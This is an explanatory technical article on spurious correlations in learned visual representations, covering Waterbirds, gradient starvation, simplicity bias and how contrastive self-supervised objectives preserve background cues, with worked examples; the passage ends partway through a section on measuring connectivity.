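# Spurious correlations in learned visual representations and the effect of training objectives

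## What does it mean for an image encoder to contain a spurious correlation?

An image encoder, or backbone, is the part of a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Researchers call this vector the picture's representation, or its features, and train small classifiers on it for tasks such as naming a bird or detecting pneumonia. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training images that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Ducks mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well on photographs of ducks by responding to the water. If the encoder's features include information about the water, every classifier trained on them can use it. How much of this information they include depends partly on the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes.

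### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

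A group is the set of images that share one combination of label and cue. Waterbirds has four:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

These counts come from the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without annotations. Other papers assign them to different groups. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four numbers but lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The original paper, by Sagawa and colleagues, shows that the *ExMap* assignment is right. It gives only one group size, 56 for waterbirds on land. If those 56 are the 5% of waterbirds with the wrong background, there are about 1,100 waterbirds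 in total, which fits *ExMap*'s 56 + 1,057 and rules out the other paper's 184 + 3,498.

Despite the 95% figure, the two backgrounds don't predict the bird type equally well. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird, but only 85.2% of the 1,241 with a water background show a waterbird. A land background is therefore much stronger evidence of a landbird than a water background is of a waterbird, and the background is most misleading for images of waterbirds on land.

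Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on this data. Its encoder f turns an image x into features z = f(x), a list of 2,048 numbers. Its head, a single linear layer, computes a weighted sum of these numbers and uses it to classify the image as a waterbird or a landbird. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head together to lower the average loss over all training images. After training, researchers can freeze the encoder, discard the head and fit a new one. They call the new head a linear probe when they use it to find out what the features contain. For example, they can train a probe to predict the background instead of the bird.

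ERM minimizes average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. A classifier that responds only to the background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on every image in the two remaining groups. A classifier that gets only the 56 waterbirds on land wrong reaches 98.8%. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, is zero for both.

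The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained was less extreme, with 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. Suppose that group is the waterbirds on land. They make up 1.17% of the training data, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.47 percentage points. Classifying all of them correctly would have raised the average only to about 97.8%. Changes in the training procedure also affected the average much less than the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ERM scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group; after a single pass through the data, it scored 93.8% and 6.7%.

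Because the test set is balanced, Sagawa and colleagues compute these average accuracies by weighting each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. If every test image counted equally, the background-only classifier's average accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%. Average accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same weighting.

### Spurious for which task?

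The background is irrelevant when the task is to name the bird, but when the task is to name the habitat, the background is the signal and the bird becomes the misleading cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on this reversed task, using the same kind of images with the same correlation, and got similar results.

Formal definitions of a spurious correlation have to assume a task, whether or not they state it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label and occurs with more than one label. In the Waterbirds training set, the background predicts the bird 95% of the time, so "non-predictive" makes sense only as a description of the intended task. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) is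 more explicit. It starts from a family of data distributions on which the classifier might have to work and looks for the classifier whose error on the worst of them is lowest. The features that this classifier relies on are the core features (called "invariant" in the paper), and the rest are spurious. Which features count as spurious therefore depends on the family. If the background matches the bird in every distribution in the family, the background can count as a core feature.

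In practice, machine learning researchers usually define spurious correlations more loosely than statisticians, who use a causal definition. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on the causal definition. In the others, a correlation counted as spurious if it failed on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), caused harm (80) or would play no part in a human's judgement (53). Some papers used more than one of these criteria.

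Sometimes all the tests for whether a correlation is spurious agree. Bell and Wang describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, which had learned to respond to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position varies from hospital to hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient. A bird's habitat is a less clear case. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant, which is safe for pasted backgrounds but less so for field photographs. An experienced birdwatcher does take habitat into account in the field, though it stops being useful evidence at a zoo.

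A labelled dataset supplies at least one task against which to judge a cue, but an encoder trained without labels has no such task. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines spurious features in this setting as those that correlate strongly with core features in most training examples but are not useful for downstream tasks, the tasks the encoder is later used for. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can apply it during training without already knowing those tasks. In the paper's example, photographs contain a large object and a small one, and the large object may keep the network from learning the small one. This is a defect only if a later task involves the small object. One frozen encoder might also serve both a bird-naming head and a habitat-mapping head. Removing the background from its features would stop the bird-naming head from relying on it but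 would also remove information the habitat-mapping head needs, so an encoder can be free of spurious cues only with respect to particular tasks.

### Present, encoded, used

People who say that a network "has" a spurious correlation may mean any of three things. They may mean that a cue is present, so that it correlates with the label in the training data. They may mean that the cue is encoded, so that it can be recovered from the features. Or they may mean that a head uses the cue, so that changing the cue changes the head's predictions. A small example, close to one that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, shows how these claims differ.

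Each image can be reduced to two numbers, b for the bird and s for the background. The value of b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, so it always equals the label y. The value of s is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it equals y with probability 0.95. The average of s × y is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the background is correlated with the label by construction.

Suppose the encoder outputs only b. The correlation in the data is unchanged, but the features no longer encode the background. Every waterbird gets the same feature regardless of background, so among waterbirds no probe can do better than always guessing the more common background. However, a probe trained and scored on all the images together can still be right 95% of the time by answering "water" for every waterbird and "land" for every landbird, because the type of bird predicts the background. When a cue is correlated with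 the label, "recoverable" therefore has to mean recoverable among images with the same label.

Now suppose the encoder outputs both b and s, so it encodes the background. A head that computes b + 0·s ignores the background and classifies every bird correctly. A head that computes b + 2s on the same features always gives an output with the same sign as s, so it is again the background-only classifier, with 95% average accuracy and zero worst-group accuracy.

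Heads in between are more typical. A head that computes b + 0.5s gives a waterbird on water a score of 1.5 and a waterbird on land a score of 0.5. Both scores are positive, so the head classifies both images correctly, though by a smaller margin on land. But real features are noisy, and if a half-hidden waterbird on land yields b = 0.3, its score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the head classifies it as a landbird. A head can therefore use a cue that changes its answers only on difficult images.

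A classification head can only use cues that the encoder's features encode. But the features can encode a cue that isn't correlated with the label in the dataset at hand. For example, an encoder that learned to represent backgrounds from other data will still represent them in a dataset where each background appears equally often with every label.

The toy data does not force a classifier to use the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues note that one would expect the classifier with the widest margin between the classes to ignore the background in this example. Trained networks still rely on backgrounds in tasks where the object's shape determines the label, which the researchers attribute to geometric and statistical imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data.

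A trained network can also support a robust classifier while its features still encode the spurious cue. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond hair and the cue is gender. They trained a classifier with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The classifier reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, but a separate probe recovered gender from its frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues note that the probe does not establish that the classifier's own head uses gender. Still, anyone who trains another head on these features needs to know that gender can remain in them despite a good worst-group score. Conversely, a classifier that relies heavily on the background may still encode the bird in its features.

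### Training objectives and benchmarks

Objectives for training an encoder fall into a few families. Training on labels reduces a head's prediction error, so it favours any feature that helps predict the label, including scenery. Training on agreement between views makes the features of two altered copies of an image, cropped or recoloured for instance, more similar, and uses some additional mechanism to keep all images from getting the same features. Reconstruction and prediction objectives train the network to fill in the pixels or features of a hidden part of an image. Image-caption matching, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, moves an image's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Objectives for invariance across environments use several labelled datasets in which the strength of the cue differs, and train the encoder to produce features for which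 the same head is the best choice in every dataset.

Researchers compare these objectives on Waterbirds and a handful of other datasets. CelebA is the largest of them built from unedited photographs, with 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Its cue, gender, works differently from the one in Waterbirds. About 24% of the women in the training set and 2% of the men are blond, so a head that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone. Gender can therefore change predictions only in doubtful cases. *ExMap* and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) both count 180 blond men in the test set and 9,767 women who are not blond, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier does on blond men. Worst-group accuracy is also coarse, because each misclassified blond man lowers the accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point.

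Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with their class. Several datasets share the name. The version in *ExMap* has two classes, digits 0–4 and 5–9, and two colours that match them 99% of the time. The version in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* gives each of the ten digits its own colour, which matches the digit 95% of the time. Because of these differences, scores on the two versions are not comparable.

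*MetaShift* (2022) is a collection of 12,868 sets of natural images sorted by context. Hamidieh and colleagues use it for the task of telling cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenery as the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues introduced Spurious CIFAR-10, which adds lines to small photographs of ten classes of object. The colour of the lines correlates with the class.

UrbanCars images combine a car, a background and a second object, each either urban or country. The label is the car's type, and the background and second object are the two spurious cues. In the version that *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes, the second object's type matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the background. If the background matches equally often, both cues differ from the label in only one image out of 400.

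## Does a classifier that relies on a cue still learn the object?

When a Waterbirds classifier misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, either its features contain too little information about the bird or its head gives the background too much weight. Replacing the head can correct only the second fault. Studies published between 2020 and 2022 found examples of both faults but reached different conclusions about which is typical. Which fault is typical depends mainly on how often the cue matches the label, how much harder the object is to learn than the cue, and whether the network had useful features for the object before training.

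### How an easy cue starves a harder feature

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usual loss for one image is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m, the margin, is y times the classifier's score, so it is large when the classifier is confidently right. If the score is a weighted sum of features, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, one image moves the weight wⱼ by an amount proportional to

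y·zⱼ / (1 + e^m).

This is 50% of y·zⱼ at m = 0, about 5% at m = 3, and about 0.25% at m = 6. So once the classifier gets an image right with high confidence, that image has almost no effect on any weight, regardless of which feature the classifier used.

Suppose 100 images are described by the two numbers from the toy example above, b for the bird and s for the background, and the background matches the label in 95 of them. Suppose also that the network learns the background quickly, while the weight on the bird is still near zero. At the start every margin is 0, and the images together push the bird's weight up with a gradient of size 100 × 0.5 = 50. The background's weight then grows until the five conflicting images push it down as hard as the other 95 push it up, which happens at log(95/5) = 2.94. By then each matching image contributes 0.05 to the gradient on the bird's weight and each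 conflicting image contributes 0.95, for a total of 4.75 + 4.75 = 9.5. This is about a fifth of the starting value, and half of it comes from the five conflicting images. If the background matches in 99 images, the gradient falls to about 2. If it matches in all 100, no image pushes the background's weight down, so that weight keeps growing and the gradient on the bird's weight falls towards zero.

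*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in an analysis of frequent and rare features. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and partly occur in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

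Pezeshki and colleagues also tried to prevent starvation by penalising large output scores, which keeps the classifier from becoming very confident. They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and the penalised version 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. However, they used the test images to choose the size of the penalty. Both networks still responded to colour. On coloured images with the digit removed, each had 9.4% accuracy, about what a classifier that followed colour alone would get. The penalised network gave the digit's shape enough influence to override colour. These results don't show whether the ordinary network failed to encode shape or encoded it but gave it too little weight.

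### Networks that ignored the harder feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on pairs of small images joined one above the other. A handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They then shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it essentially unchanged. Four architectures gave this result, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

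Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to rely on easily learned features. Shah and colleagues described an extreme version, in which networks trained on synthetic data relied on a simple feature that gave 95% accuracy and ignored more complex ones that gave 100%. This lowered accuracy even on ordinary test examples. The same networks learned the complex features once the simple one was removed.

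Shuffling shows which features a classifier uses but doesn't measure which ones it encodes. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested encoding directly by training linear probes on networks that had learned from images of shapes with various textures and colours. When shape and colour always went together and either one gave the label, probes recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily probes could recover these features from an untrained network.

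A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. A single linear layer could read the easy feature, while the hard one required an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether its inputs differ, so no single input is informative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. When the network relied on the easy feature, the hard one was largely missing from the representation, so a new head could not have restored it.

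### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues argued that such failures are less common in realistic data. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
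| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. On an ordinary image, a network's score was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the toy head b + 0.5s. The bottom row of the table makes the other scores harder to interpret. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the correlation, yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained at 95%, so unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy too.

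There is little sign that birds were much harder to learn than backgrounds here. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. At 100% correlation, it scored 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds, almost a mirror image of the original result.

These networks had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A new head on the features of an ImageNet network that had not been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. When training started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new head raised it only to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In both cases the new head was trained on equal numbers of images from each group. The Waterbirds experiment therefore shows that training on correlated data can leave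 existing bird features intact, but not that a network would learn those features from such data.

### Dominoes

To test learning without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images called Dominoes, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half shows a 0 or a 1 and is the cue. The lower half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The cue matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

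When the upper digit was 100% correlated with the label, the classifiers relied on it and scored 0% on the worst group, as in the earlier study. At 95% and 99% correlation, a new head trained on balanced groups classified the lower half from the frozen features almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue, even when the lower half showed a car or truck.

The results at 100% correlation need a control, because features learned for one picture may happen to be useful for another. The researchers trained an encoder on the upper digits alone and then fitted a head to predict the lower half. This control scored 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles (cars and trucks). Networks trained on the full images scored higher for 7s and 9s, at 99%, but only matched the control for clothes and vehicles. Decoding failed for vehicles, and the high score for clothes is no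 evidence that the network had learned anything about them, since an encoder trained only on digits did equally well.

On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, encoding declined much more slowly than accuracy as the spurious correlation grew. At 95% correlation, the original classifier scored 40.8% on the worst group and a new head scored 91.6%. At 99.5%, the original classifier scored 0% and the new head scored 80.4%.

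The two sides mostly tested different conditions. Shah and colleagues used a perfect correlation in their vehicle images and measured which features the classifier used, while Kirichenko and colleagues found that classifiers usually encoded the core feature even when the correlation was only slightly below 100%. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment is an exception, because its easy feature was far from perfectly predictive, but it had only 256 training examples and a particularly difficult feature.

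### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved when training prioritizes a cue in a simple nonlinear case. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. Both layers of a two-layer network are trained together on the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a new batch of examples at each step.

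At first, the gradient towards the cue is proportional to ½ − λ, while the gradient towards the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about √d. The cue soon determines nearly every prediction. As margins on the matching examples grow, the XOR feature's growth slows exponentially, which is another case of gradient starvation. The conflicting examples counteract the cue's growth, which continues only while e^(−margin) is larger than λ.

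The proof therefore assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as d grows. It also places conditions on the network's width, batch size, learning rate and initial weights. Under these assumptions, accuracy tends to 100% on matching examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even after enough training steps to learn XOR without the cue. The theorem describes the network at that point and does not rule out that it would learn the XOR feature with much longer training.

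The evidence is weaker but more encouraging if λ stays constant as d grows. In simulations with a large enough λ, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a single idealised neuron. Its margin from the cue settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance as in the 100-image example, and the XOR feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict with the cue, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Compared with 5%, learning XOR would take about three times as long at 1% and twenty times as long at 0.1%.

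Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already found much of this in experiments on similar data. With an unlimited supply of examples, their networks learned the core feature perfectly even when the cue matched 99% of labels. Simpler cues delayed this learning more, and the delay rose sharply once the correlation between cue and label passed a threshold. The networks' features still encoded the cue after the core feature had been learned.

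These results matter for two remedies. Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a new head on balanced groups, needs an encoder that has learned both features. The constant-λ simulations support this assumption when training is long enough. Under the theorem's conditions, however, the weights for XOR barely grow beyond their random starting values, so the encoder would give a new head little more information about XOR than an untrained network would. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. This works only if the first network has learned the cue but not yet the object. Qiu and colleagues constructed data in which networks learn both at once, and showed that methods of this kind can fail completely.

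### When the core feature survives

A classifier can learn a cue before the core feature even if the cue doesn't match every label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for when this happens, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the core feature and α measures how often the cue matches the label. A cue 1.12 times as strong as the core feature meets the condition at α = 0.95, but at α = 0.6 it would have to be more than five times as strong.

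Whether a classifier learns the core feature depends partly on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels, which includes both the rule and the corrections for its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule for recognising birds is 2,000 bits longer than a rule for recognising backgrounds. If the background rule is wrong for 5% of images, correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the bird rule gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 images. If the background rule is wrong for 1%, this takes about 25,000 images. If it is never wrong, it always gives the shorter description.

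Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits switched features in the order their theory predicted. However, more data is not always safer, because with enough of it a network may switch from the core feature to a complicated rule that also uses clues about where each image came from.

The training algorithm matters too, but the evidence conflicts. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Adam gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it made the core feature easier to decode in Dominoes images of digits and vehicles. But switching to Adam did not help in a two-feature example that Pezeshki and colleagues studied.

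*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that computing each training step from the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features. The XOR theorem shows SGD favouring a cue, but it requires very large batches, which remove most of that randomness. The two results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other.

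Pretraining can make up for a small dataset or a strong correlation, because a network that already has features for the object doesn't need to learn them. How much it helps depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head to identify hair colour on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.1% on unchanged ImageNet features, 85.0% with an encoder trained on CelebA from random weights, and 88.3% with an encoder that started from ImageNet weights and was then trained on CelebA. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA was large enough for the network to learn most of what it needed despite the correlation.

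## How can training two views of an image to agree preserve a cue?

Much pretraining now uses no labels, so a model can't learn to use the background as a shortcut to the right label during that training. It may still encode the background, because training it to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image rewards encoding any property that survives the alteration, and in a photo of a bird, the background often survives better than the bird.

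### From two views to a loss

Invariance-based self-supervised learning randomly alters each image twice to make two views, called a positive pair. An encoder turns each view into features, and a projection head turns those features into a vector called an embedding. The projection head is a few extra layers that researchers usually discard after training. The loss is lower when the two embeddings are more similar. Each method also adds something to prevent collapse, a useless solution in which every image gets the same embedding.

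Contrastive methods prevent collapse by comparing each image with others. SimCLR, a widely used example, minimizes the InfoNCE loss. As von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, explain, in a batch of K images this loss adds up one term for each image i:

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

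Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the embeddings of the two views of image i, and the sum runs over all K images in the batch. The function sim measures the similarity of two embeddings, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature τ sets how much differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for zᵢ out of K candidates. With K = 4, a collapsed encoder makes all candidates equally similar, and the loss for each image is log 4 = 1.39. With τ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.001 if the right partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the others have 0.1.

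This formula does not refer to objects. If the four images have different background colours and both views of each image keep its colour, an encoder that stores only background colour can match every pair.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed a similar loss that is easier to analyse:

L(f) = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

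E stands for an average, x and x⁺ are views of the same image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image. The first term rewards a large dot product between the embeddings of x and x⁺. The second penalizes any nonzero dot product between the embeddings of x and x⁻.

Other methods prevent collapse without pushing different images apart. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes how Barlow Twins correlates every number in one view's embedding with every number in the other's across the batch, and moves the resulting matrix towards the identity matrix. VICReg uses separate terms to align the views, keep each number in the embedding varying between images, and discourage correlations between the numbers. SimSiam relies on a "stop-gradient", so each update treats one view's output as a fixed target for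 the other. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, and centres and sharpens the copy's output to prevent the same output for every image.

### What the views share

In all these methods, training may keep anything that the two views share and discards only what differs between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised objective. They divide an image's properties into content, which is always the same in both views, and style, which may change.

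The theorem assumes that a smooth, invertible process generates each image from continuous content and style variables, and that practically all combinations of their values can occur. The alterations never change the content, but every style variable has some chance of changing, including by small amounts. The embedding has as many numbers as there are content variables. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two views' embeddings minus the embeddings' entropy, which measures how widely they spread out. InfoNCE approximates this objective when the comparison includes a very large number of other images.

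At the optimum, the embedding is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all of the content and nothing more. If it depended on a style variable, some positive pairs would have different embeddings, which would raise the first term. The proof shows that an embedding with the greatest possible entropy must be invertible, so it cannot leave out any of the content.

The theorem defines "content" without reference to any later task, so a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray is content if both views always show it. Esser and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that a crop can cut a tumour out of a medical image. If crops do this often, the tumour counts as style, and training may discard it.

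A style variable can remain predictable from the embedding even when training discards it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five content and five style variables, measuring how well the embedding predicted each kind by R², the share of variance explained. R² for content was at least 0.98 throughout. For style, it was 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. Part of the increase arose because content then predicts much of the style, just as a probe can predict the background from the type of bird. The rest probably came from spare capacity. When the content variables were correlated, the embedding needed fewer than five numbers to store them and used the remainder for style.

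The researchers then trained SimCLR on rendered scenes, each showing one of seven objects under a spotlight against a coloured background. The table gives scores for predicting the object and the background colour from the embedding. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.14 for the object and 0 for the colour.

| How the two views differ | Object | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
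| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Object and spotlight moved in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the embedding encoded the background colour perfectly and nothing about which object was present. Adding colour distortion reversed this, because the encoder could no longer use colour to match two views of the same image and had to use something else.

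The third row also shows that the theorem's prediction can fail in practice. Small crops are supposed to leave the object's identity unchanged, so the embedding should have kept identity as content. When the researchers moved the object and spotlight in the renderer instead of cropping the image, the embedding kept both properties. They suggest several reasons for the difference. Crops and colour distortions produce images that the renderer never would, and they change several properties at once. Training also uses a limited number of comparison images and may not reach the optimum. In practice, a shared property may not survive, and a conspicuous one can displace the others.

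Whether the embedding keeps the background colour depends on both the alterations and the training loss. Adding random rotations to small crops and colour distortion brought the background colour back into the embedding. With Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR, small crops and colour distortion gave background scores of 0.85 or 0.16, depending on how heavily the loss penalized correlations between different numbers in the embedding.

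These scores describe the network's final output, where the loss applies. One layer earlier, the SimCLR network trained with small crops and colour distortion still had a background score of 0.58, compared with 0.02 at the output. Researchers usually discard the last layers and use the features from before them, so the features they use can still contain a cue that training has removed from the output.

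### A four-group example

So far we have treated each property as either shared between the two views or varied, but real alterations preserve some properties more often than others. Hamidieh and colleagues analysed this case using a small example with the spectral contrastive loss. Their paper swaps the symbols for two quantities between the definitions and the proof, so its formulas can appear to give the opposite result. The derivation below uses different notation.

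Take the four Waterbirds groups and make them equally large, so that background and bird type are uncorrelated. As before, b = ±1 stands for the bird, and w = ±1 now stands for the background, with +1 for waterbirds and for water. A crop can make an image ambiguous. If it cuts off a waterbird's bill and feet, the rest might equally have come from a landbird. Two views of one image can therefore look like members of different groups. Suppose that they

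- stay in the same group with probability r = 0.5,
- share only the cue (the background) with probability s = 0.3,
- share only the class (the type of bird) with probability c = 0.15,
- share neither with probability g = 0.05.

HaoChen and colleagues showed that minimizing the spectral loss amounts to factorizing a matrix of how often each pair of views comes from the same image. The best embedding consists of the matrix's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. In this example, the eigenvectors are simple patterns across the four groups, and each eigenvalue is the average agreement between two views on that pattern. For the cue, this is the average of w·w⁺, where w and w⁺ are the backgrounds of the first and second views. The product is +1 when the views have the same background, with probability r + s, and −1 when they don't, with probability c + g.

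| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Value here | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, w | r + s − c − g | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Class, b | r + c − s − g | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Whether they match, w·b | r + g − s − c | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A collapsed embedding has a loss of −1 at best. Each pattern added to the embedding reduces the loss by the square of that pattern's eigenvalue, so storing the cue reduces it four times as much as storing the class. The dataset's groups are balanced, so this difference comes from the alterations. The cue's eigenvalue minus the class's is 2(s − c), where s and c are how often the alterations change the apparent class and the apparent background, respectively. The cue therefore comes first whenever s is greater than c, and the class would come first if the two values were swapped.

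Suppose the embedding has room for only the constant and one other pattern. Storing the cue gives a loss of −1.36 and storing the class gives −1.09, so the optimal embedding stores the cue and drops the class. A waterbird and a landbird on the same background then get identical embeddings, and any head gives them the same output.

If the embedding has room for all the patterns, it stores the class too, but at a smaller scale than the cue. The cue becomes √0.6·w, or about 0.77w, and the class becomes √0.3·b, or about 0.55b. Suppose we train a head on images in which cue and class always agree. Apart from the two parts of the embedding that are constant in this training set, all waterbirds are at (0.77, 0.55) and all landbirds are at (−0.77, −0.55). The maximum-margin head, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, weights each feature in proportion to how far apart these two points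 are along it. Its score is 0.6w + 0.3b. A waterbird on water scores 0.9, but a waterbird on land scores −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3, so the head classifies it as a landbird. If both features had the same scale, the waterbird on land would score 0, which is a tie.

The scale of a feature doesn't limit what a linear head can compute, because the head can undo any such rescaling by changing its weights, as HaoChen and colleagues proved. Scale matters only when the head is trained to maximize a margin or with a penalty on large weights, and the training data don't determine which feature it should use. With all four groups in its training set, the maximum-margin head in this example would use only the class feature.

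HaoChen and colleagues also proved that features trained with their loss support an accurate linear classifier if alterations almost never make images of different classes look alike. In this example, two views of one image differ in apparent class 35% of the time, so the guarantee is weak.

### Measuring which property survives

Hamidieh and colleagues tried to measure whether real alterations behave like those in the example. They call the counterparts of s and c "spurious connectivity" and "invariant connectivity". They trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to distinguish two groups at a time, then tested them on images altered by cropping and similar operations. A classifier makes more errors if the alterations often make one group look like the other. The average error estimates spurious connectivity when the two groups have the same cue but different classes, and invariant connectivity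 when they have the same class but different cues.

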